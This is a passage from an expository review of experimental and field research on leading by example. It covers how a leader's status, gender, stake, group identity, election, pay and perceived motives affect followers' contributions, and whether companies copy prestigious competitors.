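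Karlan and List also report a test on the website of Charity Navigator, which rates charities. About a million visitors saw a link to a list of charities fighting child malnutrition, and some were told in the link that the Gates Foundation had picked the charities. This version raised more than twice as much money per visitor, but the share of visitors who donated was no higher. Only about 80 people donated in total, fewer than one in 10,000 visitors, so a few large gifts could account for the difference.

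None of these tests compares the Gates Foundation with a named donor of lower status, so the results could also mean that people prefer any identifiable donor to an anonymous one. Karlan and List argue that, if so, naming the foundation should also have increased giving among people who had not given to the two poverty charities. They found no clear effect in that group.

### When a superior gives first

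*Workplace fundraising* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that employees gave less after learning how much a superior had donated than after learning how much a coworker had donated, even though employees depend on managers for pay and promotion. An earlier version in Chinese, *工作场所募捐* (余, 陈 and colleagues, 2025), describes the seven experiments, which involved 1,865 employed adults in total.

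The first experiment also varied the size of the earlier donation. Participants gave more when that donation was larger, and this effect did not differ significantly between superiors and coworkers. They gave less after a superior's donation than after a coworker's, whether the donation was large or small. This comparison is only with coworkers, so a superior's donation may still raise more than no example at all.

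Jiang and colleagues argue that a superior's donation reminds employees of their own lower position, pay and prospects. Donations rose when participants were asked to imagine that they were doing better than the superior or coworker. But in an experiment with several kinds of superior, feelings of disadvantage explained only about a seventh of the difference between superiors and coworkers, so most of that difference must have another cause.

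The superior's power over the employee is unlikely to explain the drop in donations. Superiors from other departments, who usually have little say over an employee's career, reduced donations almost as much as direct superiors did. Higher-level superiors reduced them most.

Employees may instead adjust for income. If someone who earns three times as much gives 300 yuan, an employee who wants to make the same sacrifice will give 100, but would give 300 to match a coworker with a similar income who gave 300. This would explain why higher-level superiors had the largest effect. It would also explain why a superior's example did not reduce donations of time in the last experiment, since superiors and employees have the same number of hours in a day. The researchers did not test this explanation.

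The experiments also differed from a real office collection. Only one of the seven clearly gave participants a real financial stake in their choice. In a real office, employees might give more because they worry that the manager will find out how much they gave.

In one of the workplace experiments in Sanders (2017), a chief executive emailed employees to ask them to give a day's salary to charity. Donations were significantly higher when the email began with the employee's name than when it began "Dear Colleague", so a more personal approach may make a distant superior more persuasive. But the experiment does not show whether rank itself helped, because every employee received the request from the same person, who asked for donations rather than giving first.

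### Is real status stronger than a ribbon?

There is no sign in the available figures that real status influences followers more than a star in the laboratory does. The table compares how followers responded to high-status leaders in Pittsburgh and in the field.

| Setting | High-status leader | Compared with | Followers' response | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh laboratory | Star | Non-star | 45% instead of 30% matched a contribution | +50% |
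| Bolivian villages | President | Random villager | About 53% instead of 50% gave at least 10 bolivianos when the leader did | +5% |
| Cologne streetcars | Rich-looking donor | Poor-looking donor | A donation was more likely | +22% |
| Fundraising letters | Gates Foundation | The same donor, unnamed | 1.06% instead of 0.84% donated | +26% |
| Workplace experiments | Superior | Coworker | Employees gave smaller amounts | Negative |

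Total contributions follow the same pattern. The adjusted estimates for Bolivia are nearly a quarter higher under presidents than under randomly chosen leaders, much less than the 80% difference in Pittsburgh.

The comparison is rough because the outcomes and comparison groups differ and the Pittsburgh figure is uncertain. A randomly chosen villager may be well respected, whereas a non-star in Pittsburgh had just missed out on a star. Villagers have also known one another for years and may already have a good idea of what their neighbours will give, so they learn less from one person's example than strangers would.

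Real status may also have a smaller effect because some of what comes with it, most clearly wealth, discourages followers from contributing. A rich leader's gift may attract attention, but it is a smaller sacrifice than the same gift from a poorer leader, so followers may feel less obliged to match it. The streetcar and workplace results could both be right if a rich donor persuades more people to give but leads each of them to give less.

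Knowledge should have the opposite effect. A village president may know what the school needs, and a foundation can pay experts to assess a charity, while the result of a trivia quiz gives followers no information about whether a project deserves money. High-status leaders should therefore have a greater advantage outside the laboratory when followers cannot judge a project for themselves. But the field experiments in which knowledge could have this influence did not find larger effects than the Pittsburgh experiment did.

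Real leaders may also have authority and the power to return favours. A local president in Bolivia helps decide which projects go ahead, and a villager might give generously to stay on good terms with her. Jack and Recalde largely removed this motive by letting followers give in private. Presidents may therefore raise more in an ordinary collection where everyone can see who gives what, but the extra money would come from their power rather than their example.

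Researchers cannot assign real status at random, but they can vary whether followers know about it. Karlan and List did this with the fundraising letters. The Gates Foundation supplied the matching money on the same terms whether or not a letter named it, so only the followers' knowledge of the donor differed. Researchers could do the same in a village if a president made one gift and they told only some of the followers who had made it. If the experiment included presidents who differed in wealth and education, it could also show which of their qualities followers respond to.

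## Do gender, wealth, shared group or being chosen change how a leader is followed?

The village presidents in Bolivia differed from their neighbours in gender, wealth and several other ways at once, and their neighbours had elected them. Laboratory experiments have varied such characteristics one at a time. The characteristics often changed how much leaders gave, but there is less evidence that they changed how followers responded to the same gift.

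### Gender

Grossman, Komai and Jensen (2015), in *Leadership and gender in groups*, studied leadership in its most basic form, where an ordinary player knew something the followers did not and the followers were free to ignore the leader. Komai and Grossman (2008), in *Leadership and Gender*, describe an earlier version of the study in full.

Participants played in groups of three, and each decided whether to invest $10 in a group project. There were three equally likely kinds of project, and only the leader knew which kind her group had. If nobody invested, everyone kept $10. A leader who invested earned the following amounts:

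| Followers who also invest | Very good project | Fairly good project | Bad project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $20 | $13 | $0 |
| One | $13 | $9 | $0 |
| Neither | $7 | $5 | $0 |

Followers could infer from a leader's investment that the project was probably not bad, which gave them a financial reason to copy her that followers in a public goods game lack. This reason was not strong, because a follower who thought the two good kinds of project equally likely would expect to earn more by investing only if she was more than 80% sure that the other follower would invest too.

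The experiment had eight sessions of ten rounds, with new groups and roles in each round. Followers knew the leader's gender in four of the sessions. In those sessions, they were about 67 percentage points more likely to invest if the leader had invested, compared with 74 points in the other four. Komai and Grossman found no significant difference in how followers responded to male and female leaders. But the margin of error on that comparison is roughly 30 points, so there could still be a sizeable bias in either direction.

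The leaders did behave differently. When the project was only fairly good, women were about 28 percentage points less likely to invest if followers would know their gender, while men invested about as often in both conditions. A leader with such a project gained $3 if both followers copied her, but lost $1 if only one did and $5 if neither did. Komai and Grossman think women led less because they expected fewer people to follow them, although their followers did not show a bias against women. However, they did not ask leaders what they expected, and the result rests on only 58 decisions by women.

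Later experiments had male and female leaders give the same advice. In *It Pays to Be a Man* (Grossman, Eckel and colleagues, 2017), groups played a game in which everyone's earnings depended on the lowest choice anyone made. After ten rounds, a leader read out a short scripted speech on how to earn the most, and the group played ten more. Followers were more likely to take the advice when a man gave it, and they paid men higher bonuses. The experiment compared how followers responded to the same speech, not to the same contribution.

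Several of the same researchers found no such difference in a more recent experiment. In *Closing the Gender Leadership Gap* (Eckel, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2025), male and female leaders improved their groups' results by similar amounts. Followers still rated women lower than men for identical advice when the winner took all the earnings, but not when the group shared the earnings equally.

*Sex differences in leadership emergence during competitions within and between groups* (Van Vugt and Spisak, 2008) reports a public goods game in which participants strongly preferred a female leader when members of their group competed with one another, and a male leader when their group competed with another group. Women were also more effective leaders than men when the competition was within the group.

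Followers' opinions of a leader don't always match her influence on them. In *Teamwork, Leadership and Gender* (Scoppa, 2018), about 430 Italian students took an exam partly in teams of three, each with a randomly chosen coordinator. Teams with a female coordinator did better because the other members performed better, yet male members tended to rate female coordinators as less effective. The coordinators organised the work and did not set an example by giving first. Together, these experiments do not show that followers consistently respond more to either gender.

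### Wealth and stake

Levati, Sutter and van der Heijden (2007), in *Leading by Example in a Public Goods Experiment with Heterogeneity*, gave group members unequal numbers of tokens. Having a leader raised contributions, but by less than in groups where everyone had the same number. Keuschnigg and Schikora (2014), reviewing this experiment in *The Dark Side of Leadership*, add that the benefit disappeared when members were unsure how many tokens the others had. That makes sense if followers judge a contribution by how much of a sacrifice it was, which they cannot do without knowing how much the leader had.

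Members took turns as leader in that experiment. Neitzel and Sääksvuori found no benefit from having a leader when the same person led an unequal group throughout. These results concern inequality within the group, so they don't show whether followers respond more to a rich leader or to a poor one.

Leaders can also differ in how much they gain from the shared project. Yu and Kocher ran their experiment in Munich with groups of four, and each player had 20 tokens per round. For every token in the pool, two members received 0.8 and the other two received 0.4. The leader was always one of the members who received 0.8 in some groups, and always one of those who received 0.4 in others.

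| Appointed leader | Leader's average contribution | Followers' total response per extra token | Response the leader needs to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains more (0.8) | 13.2 | About 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Gains less (0.4) | 7.1 | About 0.8 or somewhat more | 1.5 |

(The total responses are sums of Yu and Kocher's estimates for the individual followers.)

The leader's stake strongly affected how much she gave but apparently had little effect on the total response. Setting an example was therefore profitable only for leaders who gained more from the pool. Average contributions were 9.2 tokens with high-stake leaders, 8.2 with low-stake leaders and 7.2 without a leader, but neither kind of leader had a statistically significant effect.

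How closely members followed a leader depended on her stake and their own. When a high-stake leader gave one more token, the other high-stake member gave about 0.6 more, but each low-stake member gave only 0.15 more. Low-stake members gave 0.28 more when the leader was also low-stake. Yu and Kocher suggest that people apply whichever idea of fairness suits them. On this account, low-stake members think that those who gain more should give more, while high-stake members think that everyone should give the same.

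### A shared group

Leaders might be more effective when they belong to the same group as their followers. Drouvelis and Nosenzo (2013), in *Group identity and leading-by-example*, tested this in groups of three. Average contributions were more than 30% higher when the leader and both followers shared an identity than when the researchers created no identities. There was no effect if only one follower shared the leader's identity, or if the two followers shared an identity that the leader did not.

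The last result suggests that the leader has to share the bond between followers. But the benefit disappeared for the whole group when only one follower was an outsider. Perhaps the follower who shared the leader's identity doubted that the outsider would follow, and so gave less. We cannot tell from the averages alone whether a shared identity made leaders more generous, followers more responsive, or both.

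Keuschnigg and Schikora studied a much deeper division, between Hindus and Muslims in the Indian city of Mangalore. They put 432 male students in groups of four, some of one religion and some mixed. Each student had 200 rupees, and the return per token was 0.5. The students had picked typical Hindu or Muslim names as pseudonyms, so the others could tell their religion.

Without a leader, mixed groups contributed about as much as groups of one religion, but with a randomly chosen leader they contributed less. Keuschnigg and Schikora attribute this to both leaders and followers. Leaders of mixed groups set poorer examples, and conditional cooperation was common only in groups of one religion. Followers were also unsure whether the others would match the leader. This is some of the best evidence that group membership changes how followers respond to a leader. However, a follower in a mixed group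 might have been reacting to the leader's religion or to that of the other followers.

*Leadership in a Public Goods Experiment with Permanent and Temporary Members* (Angelova, Güth and Kocher, 2019) studied groups with two permanent members, who stayed together for ten rounds, and two temporary members, who moved to a new group after every round. It compared groups in which everyone chose at the same time with groups in which one of the two pairs chose first. Each condition had 72 participants, with 20 tokens per round and a return of 0.5.

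Contributions averaged 11.5 tokens when everyone chose together, 10.2 when the permanent members led and 7.5 when the temporary members led. Only the average under temporary leaders was significantly lower than when everyone chose together. Permanent members still followed temporary leaders closely, each giving about 0.8 tokens more for every one-token rise in the leaders' average contribution. Temporary followers each gave about 0.58 tokens more for the same rise in the permanent leaders' average.

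The temporary leaders did so badly because they gave little, about 8 tokens on average according to regression estimates, compared with nearly 12 for permanent leaders. Permanent members copied these low contributions, the next temporary leaders followed what the permanent members had just given, and contributions kept falling. Angelova and colleagues point out that having two leaders and two followers creates uncertainty within each pair, which may have made cooperation harder in both versions.

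### Being chosen

An election can improve leadership by putting a better person in charge or by making people more willing to follow whoever wins. Only the second is an effect of legitimacy, meaning that followers accept the leader's right to lead. To measure it, researchers need to compare how followers respond when elected and unelected leaders take the same action.

In 2011, Levy and colleagues tested non-binding suggestions about how much to contribute, made by elected leaders, randomly chosen leaders or a computer. According to Keuschnigg and Schikora, only the human leaders could establish norms of cooperation. Followers therefore seem to care who makes a suggestion as well as what it is, but the result does not show that being elected adds anything. Brandts, Cooper and Weber found in 2015 that elected leaders were more effective than randomly chosen ones in a coordination game. Those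 leaders communicated with the group instead of contributing first, so the elected ones may have done better because their messages were better.

There is more evidence on leaders who volunteer. *Who are the Voluntary Leaders?* (Préget, Nguyen-Van and Willinger, 2012) reviews an experiment by Rivas and Sutter in which groups with volunteer leaders contributed about 50% more than groups without a leader and almost 80% more than groups whose leader had no choice. This may be because generous people are more likely to volunteer, or because followers value a gift more from someone who chose to go first.

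Yu and Kocher's results favour the first explanation. Low-stake members who volunteered to lead gave 14.5 tokens on average, about twice as much as those the researchers appointed. Their followers gave slightly more than followers of appointed leaders, but the difference was not significant. For each extra token from the leader, low-stake followers gave 0.35 more if she had volunteered and 0.28 more if she had not. With high-stake leaders, followers responded about the same either way. Because followers did not match the volunteers' larger contributions, volunteers fell further behind their followers in earnings than appointed leaders did.

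Relying on volunteers can also leave a group without a leader. In Munich, nobody volunteered in about a quarter of the rounds, and contributions in those rounds fell to 4.6 tokens, below the 7.2 in groups that never had a leader. The lack of a volunteer may discourage everyone. But most of these rounds came in the second half of the game, when contributions are usually low anyway, so the comparison probably overstates the damage.

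In Valencia, followers imitated the best scorers more closely, but these leaders had both earned their position and gained status from it, so that experiment cannot isolate legitimacy either. To isolate it, researchers could hold an election, toss a coin to decide whether the winner takes office by vote or by lottery, and tell followers only the final method. The same kind of person would lead in both cases, and reply tables would show whether followers gave more to match an elected leader's gift.

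### Who steps forward

Préget and colleagues used reply tables to classify 40 students in Montpellier by type, then had them play 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. In each round, the first person to contribute within 60 seconds became the leader. Conditional cooperators led in 32% of rounds, although they could have waited to see what others gave, and non-cooperators led in only 16%. Leaders gave 12.8 tokens on average and followers 7.2. After adjustment for other differences, non-cooperators who led did not give significantly less than conditional cooperators who led. In Nottingham, where everyone had to decide as a leader, non-cooperators gave very little. When they can choose whether to lead, they may do so mainly in rounds when they expect a large gift to pay off.

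Bruttel and Fischbacher (2010), in *Taking the initiative. What motivates leaders?*, looked for leadership in a game with no mention of it. Ninety-six students in Konstanz played in groups of eight. In each round they were paired, and each picked a number from 2 to 100. Whoever picked the lower number earned that amount and the other earned nothing, so people undercut one another until earnings were very small. Then somebody would pick a high number, often 100, giving up that round's earnings to get the group back to high numbers.

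The people who did this first in their groups were more generous in separate decisions about dividing money, and more willing to accept a smaller share if it raised the total. These leaders were more often men, scored higher on a test of reflective thinking and liked attention. In about 16% of the rounds in which they led, they paid to show the others their seat number, which non-leaders did less than 1% of the time. Attitude to risk made no difference. Unlike the strong cooperators in Nottingham, they were not too optimistic about followers, perhaps because they saw the whole group's choices after every round. They still earned less than the others. Eichenseer likewise attributes the small share of people willing to lead in public goods experiments to the fact that followers only partly match them.

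### Which effects are consistent?

The most consistent finding is that groups do better under volunteers than under leaders who had no choice. Rivas and Sutter found this, as did Haigner and Wakolbinger in an experiment that Préget and colleagues also review. In the Munich experiment, it was true only for leaders with a low stake, and mainly in the early rounds. Leaders also consistently achieved less in divided groups in the experiments on identity and religion, although only the Indian experiment shows that followers responded less. The findings on the leader's stake and on permanent members each come from a single experiment. Leaders with more to gain gave more but drew about the same total response. Permanent members also gave more as leaders than temporary members did, but followers copied them no more closely.

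## Does it matter what followers think of the leader's motives?

In Munich, followers responded about equally to volunteers and to appointed leaders, although someone who volunteers to go first may seem to care more about the group. An organisation that declares a mission claims more openly to act for a cause and not for its own gain. Followers who believe this might respond more to the same gift, or they might resent a leader who seems better than they are. Experiments on paid leaders give some support to the idea that followers respond more. Plenty of evidence shows resentment, but almost all of it comes from situations without a first mover.

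### What a gift reveals

Followers can't see a leader's motives, so they infer them from her actions. A costly act is informative only if a selfish person would not have done it. In the yes-or-no game with m = 0.75, for example, giving costs the leader 25 cents. Suppose a quarter of leaders are sincere and always give, while the rest care only about money.

- If leaders expect no response from followers, selfish leaders keep their money, so any leader who gives must be sincere.
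- If someone pays leaders 30 cents for giving, selfish leaders give too. A follower who sees a gift then learns nothing from it, and the chance that the leader is sincere is still one in four.

Influence over followers works like such a payment. Suppose followers match 60% of gifts when they are sure the leader is sincere, never match a gift they know to be selfish, and never give after a refusal. If they trusted every gift, a selfish leader would gain 0.6 × 75 − 25 = 20 cents by giving. More selfish leaders would then give, and followers would become suspicious. The increase in selfish giving stops when followers match only a third of gifts, because selfish leaders then break even by giving. At that point about 27% of selfish leaders give, and 56% of gifts come from sincere leaders.

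A sincere leader could regain followers' trust by publicly giving up her 75-cent share of the follower's contribution. No selfish leader would want to copy her, so followers could go back to matching 60% of her gifts.

In anonymous games, however, followers seem to care little whether the leader profited from contributing. In Cartwright and Lovett's experiment, setting an example was profitable when the marginal per capita return was 0.8 but not when it was 0.4. Contributing was therefore better evidence of good motives at 0.4, yet conditional cooperators responded slightly less to it. This may be partly because contributing also cost the followers more at 0.4.

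In Yu and Kocher's experiment, low-stake followers responded less to high-stake leaders, who profited from setting an example, than to low-stake leaders, even though the followers faced the same costs under both. They may have discounted gifts that were self-interested. But high-stake followers responded most to high-stake leaders, so followers may simply have been comparing their own stakes with the leader's.

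### Paying people to lead

In *Leadership and Incentives*, Cappelen, Reme and colleagues (2016) varied how much people were paid for leading in a public goods game. In one version, everyone contributed at the same time. In the other three, participants could volunteer to lead their group and contribute first. Leaders received no pay in one of these versions, moderate pay in another and higher pay in the third.

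Moderate pay worked best. The working paper reports that it raised average contributions by 63% compared with unpaid leaders and by more than 90% compared with no leader, which implies that unpaid leaders raised contributions by only about a sixth over having no leader.

Higher pay lowered contributions again, for two reasons. It attracted less morally motivated leaders, who gave less, and it made followers less responsive to the leader's example, an effect Cappelen and colleagues call social crowding-out. They also found signs of this crowding-out in a survey of the general population.

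Leaders usually earn less than their followers, so a cooperative person may hesitate to volunteer. Moderate pay probably covered enough of that loss to persuade cooperative people to volunteer without attracting those who only wanted the money.

Leaders were paid for leading, not for each token they contributed, so a selfish volunteer could take the money and still give little. Followers could therefore learn little about a leader's motives from her volunteering for high pay, but they may still have learned something from a large contribution afterwards. Followers may also have had a reason to give less that was unrelated to her motives. Pay makes the leader richer, and people who dislike being worse off than others may not want to match her contribution even if they trust her completely.

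*Leading by Example in Socially Driven Organizations* (Schuhmacher, Towry and Zureich, 2022) is the closest test of a declared mission combined with visible self-interest. It reports two experiments on organisations with social missions. When followers could not see the leader's pay contract, they contributed more if the leader did. When they could see it, the leader's contribution had less effect on their contributions if her fixed pay was high or her variable pay was strong. A change in leaders' generosity alone would not explain this weaker response.

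Variable pay that rises with the organisation's results gives a leader a selfish reason to contribute, so her contribution is weaker evidence that she cares about the mission. Fixed pay doesn't create this problem, because she receives it whatever she contributes. But fixed pay may still have reduced followers' response to her contribution, because contributing is a smaller sacrifice for a well-paid leader or because followers thought a high salary would attract people who cared about money.

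Pay can also put followers off when they can't learn anything about the leader from it. In two experiments with 318 and 327 participants, Peters and colleagues (2024) created temporary organisations with a small or large pay gap between leader and workers. When the gap was large, workers identified less with the leader and were less willing to follow her, at least at first. This happened whether the researchers or the leader set the gap.

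Visible self-interest therefore seems to reduce a leader's influence, but it is unclear how much of this comes from doubts about her motives. All three studies varied leaders' pay, which also affects fairness and the size of the leader's sacrifice. None held pay constant and changed only what followers believed about the leader's motives.

### Resentment of generous people

A leader who gave a lot and gave up her share of the proceeds would look sincere, but people might not want her in their group. While studying how groups tolerate members who abuse a shared resource, Parks and Stone found by accident that participants also wanted to expel members who contributed much and used little (*The desire to expel unselfish members from the group*, 2010).

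Two follow-up studies gave the same result and ruled out the explanation that the unselfish person seemed confused or unpredictable. In a fourth study, some participants thought this person was setting an undesirable standard, and others saw them as a rule breaker. According to Washington State University, where Parks worked, participants often complained that the person was making them look bad and only occasionally suspected ulterior motives. Most of the hostility therefore did not come from doubts about sincerity, and better proof of good motives would not have removed it.

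Participants in these studies said whom they wanted to expel, and wanting to expel someone is different from refusing to copy them. A leader in a standard public goods game also provokes less comparison, because she automatically gets her share of the pool and can't refuse it.

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, measured hostility by how much people would pay to act on it. They recruited 1,120 students in 16 cities to play in groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens per round, and every token contributed to the group returned 0.4 tokens to each member. Each group played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the latter, students saw what the others had contributed and could spend up to ten tokens on punishing each of them, with each token spent taking three from the person punished.

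In every city, some students punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, which the researchers call antisocial punishment. It was rarest in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham and most common in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh. The table shows average contributions in these six cities, out of 20 tokens.

| City | Antisocial punishment | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
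| Boston | Rare | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | Rare | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Nottingham | Rare | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Riyadh | Common | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | Common | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | Common | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Punishment roughly doubled or tripled contributions in the first three cities but did not raise them in the last three. Across all 16 cities, contributions in the rounds with punishment were lower where antisocial punishment was more common (rank correlation −0.90). The pattern also held among groups in the same city, where each extra point of average antisocial punishment in a group was associated with contributions about 1.3 tokens lower in later rounds. Students punished contributors more heavily in countries with weak rule of law and in those where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging.

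Much of this was probably revenge. Low contributors who had been punished could guess that high contributors were responsible, and students who had just been punished were more likely to punish contributors in the next round. Antisocial punishment also includes punishing people who contributed the same amount as the punisher. In most cities, students punished these equal contributors more than they punished higher contributors, which is the opposite of what we would expect if exceptional generosity caused the hostility.

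In *Why we sometimes hate the good guy*, published in The Conversation, Barclay writes that about 20% of all punishment in public goods games falls on the most cooperative members. He and Pleasant tested one possible reason in *Why Hate the Good Guy?* (2018). Some participants played an ordinary public goods game with punishment. Others played it in front of an observer, who then picked one of them as a partner for a later task.

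People prefer cooperative partners, so a player who wants an observer to pick her can either contribute more or get the best contributors to contribute less. Pleasant and Barclay found that players punished high contributors more when competing to be picked. According to the University of Guelph's *People Love to Hate on Do-Gooders, Especially at Work* (2018), they did so even when it reduced the whole group's benefits. The Association for Psychological Science explains that the researchers also checked for confusion and revenge.

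This suggests that a reputation for virtue is most likely to provoke attacks when followers compete with the leader for something that depends on looking virtuous. The villagers in Bolivia had no reason to compete with their president in this way, and neither did the passengers in Cologne with a stranger who gave first. But Pleasant and Barclay's players did not follow a leader, so the experiment shows that rivals attack generous people, but not that rivals refuse to copy generous people.

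### Feeling judged

People may resent a virtuous person because they expect her to look down on them. *Do-Gooder Derogation* (Minson and Monin, 2011) studied this by asking meat eaters about vegetarians. In the first study, 47 students rated the morality of vegetarians and non-vegetarians and predicted how vegetarians would rate both groups. On a seven-point scale, the students rated vegetarians 0.32 points higher than non-vegetarians, but they expected vegetarians to put the difference at 2.89 points.

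The students also listed three words they associated with vegetarians, and 47% gave at least one negative word, such as "preachy". The more superior they expected vegetarians to feel, the more negative their words were (r = −0.52).

A second study, with 255 students, tested whether thinking about this judgement causes hostility. Half of the students considered how vegetarians would judge them before rating vegetarians on traits such as kindness and intelligence, and the other half considered it after giving their ratings. On a scale where higher numbers are more negative, the average rating was 3.79 in the first group and 3.62 in the second, a modest difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

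Both averages are on the favourable side of the scale's midpoint, 4. In the first study, 53% of students gave only neutral or positive words. Guidetti, Graziani and Cavazza (2022) similarly conclude from that study that meat eaters generally have neutral or even positive attitudes to vegetarians, although less positive than their attitudes to other people with restricted diets.

People can also dislike someone and still move towards her position, so a poor opinion of a leader doesn't prove that she has no influence. Students who first considered how vegetarians would judge them rated vegetarians lower, but they also defended eating meat slightly less, scoring 4.92 instead of 5.15 on a seven-point scale. The difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10), though it became significant once Minson and Monin controlled for how students had rated vegetarians. Another explanation they offer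 is that the other students defended their diet more strongly because they answered the questions about meat right after thinking about being judged.

### Why first movers may provoke less resentment

The timing of a good deed affects how people react to it. Minson and Monin describe an earlier experiment by Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, in which participants judged someone who had been asked to pick a burglar from a line-up. The evidence pointed to the only Black suspect. Participants who only observed liked a person who refused to choose, and who called the task offensive, more than one who accused the Black suspect. But participants who had already accused him themselves disliked the person who refused, because they thought that person would disapprove of them.

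In the first round of a leadership game, followers are more like the observers because they have not yet done anything that would look bad beside the leader's gift. They can also avoid an unfavourable comparison by matching the gift. This advantage may shrink in later rounds, when some followers already have low contributions to defend.

A leader who gives first also has no existing pattern to break. Baylor University's *"Big Givers" Get Punished for Being Nonconformists* describes an experiment by Irwin and Horne in which 310 participants each divided 100 points between themselves and their group. Each participant saw four contributions, contributed fifth, and then saw the sixth and last. The other members were simulated, and the last one always gave either much less or much more than the rest. Participants punished the very generous last giver for departing from what everyone else had done.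 A leader who gives the same amount first may instead set the norm.

A good reputation can also help. In his doctoral thesis, Barclay (2005) found that people tended to trust group members who had been cooperative in other situations. In Willer's experiments, generous people gained status and influence. These benefits are more likely when followers want to work with the leader than when they compete with her to look good. Neither finding shows that followers give more in response to the same contribution when they think well of the leader's motives.

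### Claims made in words

Anyone can easily claim good intentions, so if followers judge motives by what a leader gives up, they should give such claims little weight. But a leader's statements can influence followers even when they are not evidence of her motives. In an experiment on honesty, d'Adda, Darai and Weber (2014) found that leaders' statements affected followers' behaviour more than the power to hand out financial rewards did. However, these statements encouraged certain conduct rather than explaining why the leader herself behaved well.

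Moral language can also put people off. In *Non-Speciesist Language Conveys Moral Commitments to Animals and Evokes Do-Gooder Derogation*, Leach and Dhont ran three studies with 1,409 adults in the United Kingdom. Some participants encountered a person who called an animal "someone" instead of "something". Meat eaters, and even vegetarians who ate eggs or dairy, were less keen to get to know that person. Meat eaters also thought the person less compassionate, although the wording was meant to show concern for animals.

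The kind of reason a leader gives may also matter. Judge, Fernando and Tan (2019), in *Derogation of Morally-Motivated Minorities*, found that people expected more reproach from a vegan who appealed to moral duty than from one who appealed to consequences, and rated the vegan who cited duty lower. A duty usually applies to everyone, so a person who cites one implies that others are failing in it. A leader might therefore cause less resentment by explaining what her contribution will achieve than by calling it an obligation. However, Judge and colleagues did not measure whether anyone followed the vegan's example.

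## Do companies copy prestigious competitors?

Companies often copy large, successful or prestigious organisations, but there is less evidence that they copy prestigious competitors in particular. The best evidence on costly responsible conduct suggests that companies respond to close competitors even when those competitors aren't especially prestigious.

### When the followers are rivals

In a public goods game, the leader and followers benefit from each other's contributions, but competing companies don't necessarily benefit from each other's responsible practices. Suppose a company adopts such a practice at a cost of $10 million a year.

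- If customers don't care about the practice, the company has to raise its prices or accept lower profits. A rival that does nothing may win some of its customers, and so profits from the leader's sacrifice.
- If customers care a great deal, the leader may take business worth $15 million a year from the rival. The rival then does better to copy, spending $10 million to win back $15 million.

When customers care about the practice, the leader is $5 million ahead until the rival copies it. After that, each company has its old customers back and pays $10 million a year for the practice. A company interested only in profit would not go first if it expected rivals to copy it quickly. In a public goods game, by contrast, a self-interested leader contributes only if she expects others to follow. The two situations are more alike when a practice benefits the whole industry, for instance by preventing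 an accident that would scare customers away from every supplier.

Unlike the participants in most experiments, companies also know one another's names and histories. Boards and managers make their decisions, and may be thinking of their own careers. And customers, investors or a new law can push several companies into the same practice, which looks like imitation from outside.

### Whom companies copy

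Haveman (1993), in *Follow the Leader*, studied how savings and loan associations, American lenders that specialise in home loans, entered new markets. They followed large and profitable associations. Evidence that they followed associations of their own size was limited and came mainly from large associations copying other large ones.

Large, profitable companies are often prestigious, but a company might copy a profitable competitor simply because its choices seem to work. *Modes of interorganizational imitation* (Haunschild and Miner, 1997) separates three kinds of copying. A company can copy what is common, what organisations with certain features do, or what has worked well for others. The study looked at which investment banks companies hired to advise them on 539 acquisitions between 1988 and 1993. A company might choose the bank that most others used, one that successful companies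 used, or one whose earlier clients had bought companies cheaply.

Haunschild and Miner found that all three kinds of copying occurred independently, but companies copied successful choices only when the results were very clear. When companies were more uncertain, they copied common choices more. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Corporations Learn from Each Other* (1997), companies sometimes hired banks whose clients had paid high prices, which Haunschild attributed to these banks being well known. Reputation may therefore make up for a poor record. But a company has to hire some bank, so copying another company's choice requires little sacrifice.

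The most direct evidence on prestige comes from a bank that sent teams to study how other organisations worked, a practice called benchmarking. Still and Strang (2009), in *Who Does an Elite Organization Emulate?*, found that the bank was especially likely to visit prestigious companies and companies it had exchanged executives with, and that these visits influenced it the most. A company's financial performance affected neither whether the bank visited nor how much the bank learned. The bank was also more likely to visit companies recognised for excellence in the area under study, but those companies did not influence it more.

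The bank paid only modest attention to its competitors, so most of this evidence shows the influence of prestigious companies it didn't compete with. Rivals may also have been less willing to let its teams visit. In an earlier paper, *In search of the Èlite* (Strang and Still, 2004), managers on benchmarking teams said they looked for solutions to particular problems and drew on success stories, but they too paid close attention to prestigious companies.

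Other organisations are more likely to copy their peers. *Emulation in Academia* reports that top administrators at American colleges and universities mostly tried to emulate institutions similar to their own, although reputation and image also influenced their choice.

### Copying to learn and copying to keep up

*Why do firms imitate each other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) divides theories of imitation between companies into two groups. In information-based theories, companies follow others that seem to know more. In rivalry-based theories, they copy a competitor to avoid falling behind or to limit the competition between them.

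Prestige should matter more when companies copy to learn than when they copy to keep up with competitors. Managers who can't judge a practice themselves may assume that a company with a good reputation knows what it is doing, much as people copy individuals they admire. They can also copy companies in other industries this way. Companies that copy to keep up should respond to whoever could take their customers, so an obscure competitor with a similar product may worry them more than a famous company with a different one.

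The benchmarking bank fits the first description better, since it learned mostly from non-competitors. But if its managers had wanted only information, a company's recognised excellence should have influenced them more than its general prestige. Perhaps pointing to a famous company made it easier to persuade their superiors.

Balzano and Giachetti (2026), in *Revisiting speed of imitation from a competitive dynamics perspective*, use a stricter definition, counting imitation as a response to a competitor only if a company deliberately reproduces what a particular rival in its own industry has done. The bank's visits to other industries would not qualify, nor would adopting an industry standard that nobody in particular started. They also point out that a company may copy late because it lacks the skills to move faster or wants to see how the practice turns out. A study limited to responses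 within a year can therefore miss some imitation.

### Why similar behaviour does not prove imitation

Two companies may adopt the same practice a few months apart without either copying the other, because they face the same pressure from customers or regulators, hire the same consultants, or read the same news. The large, profitable lenders in Haveman's study may have entered attractive markets first because they had the money to move quickly, and others may have followed because the markets were still attractive.

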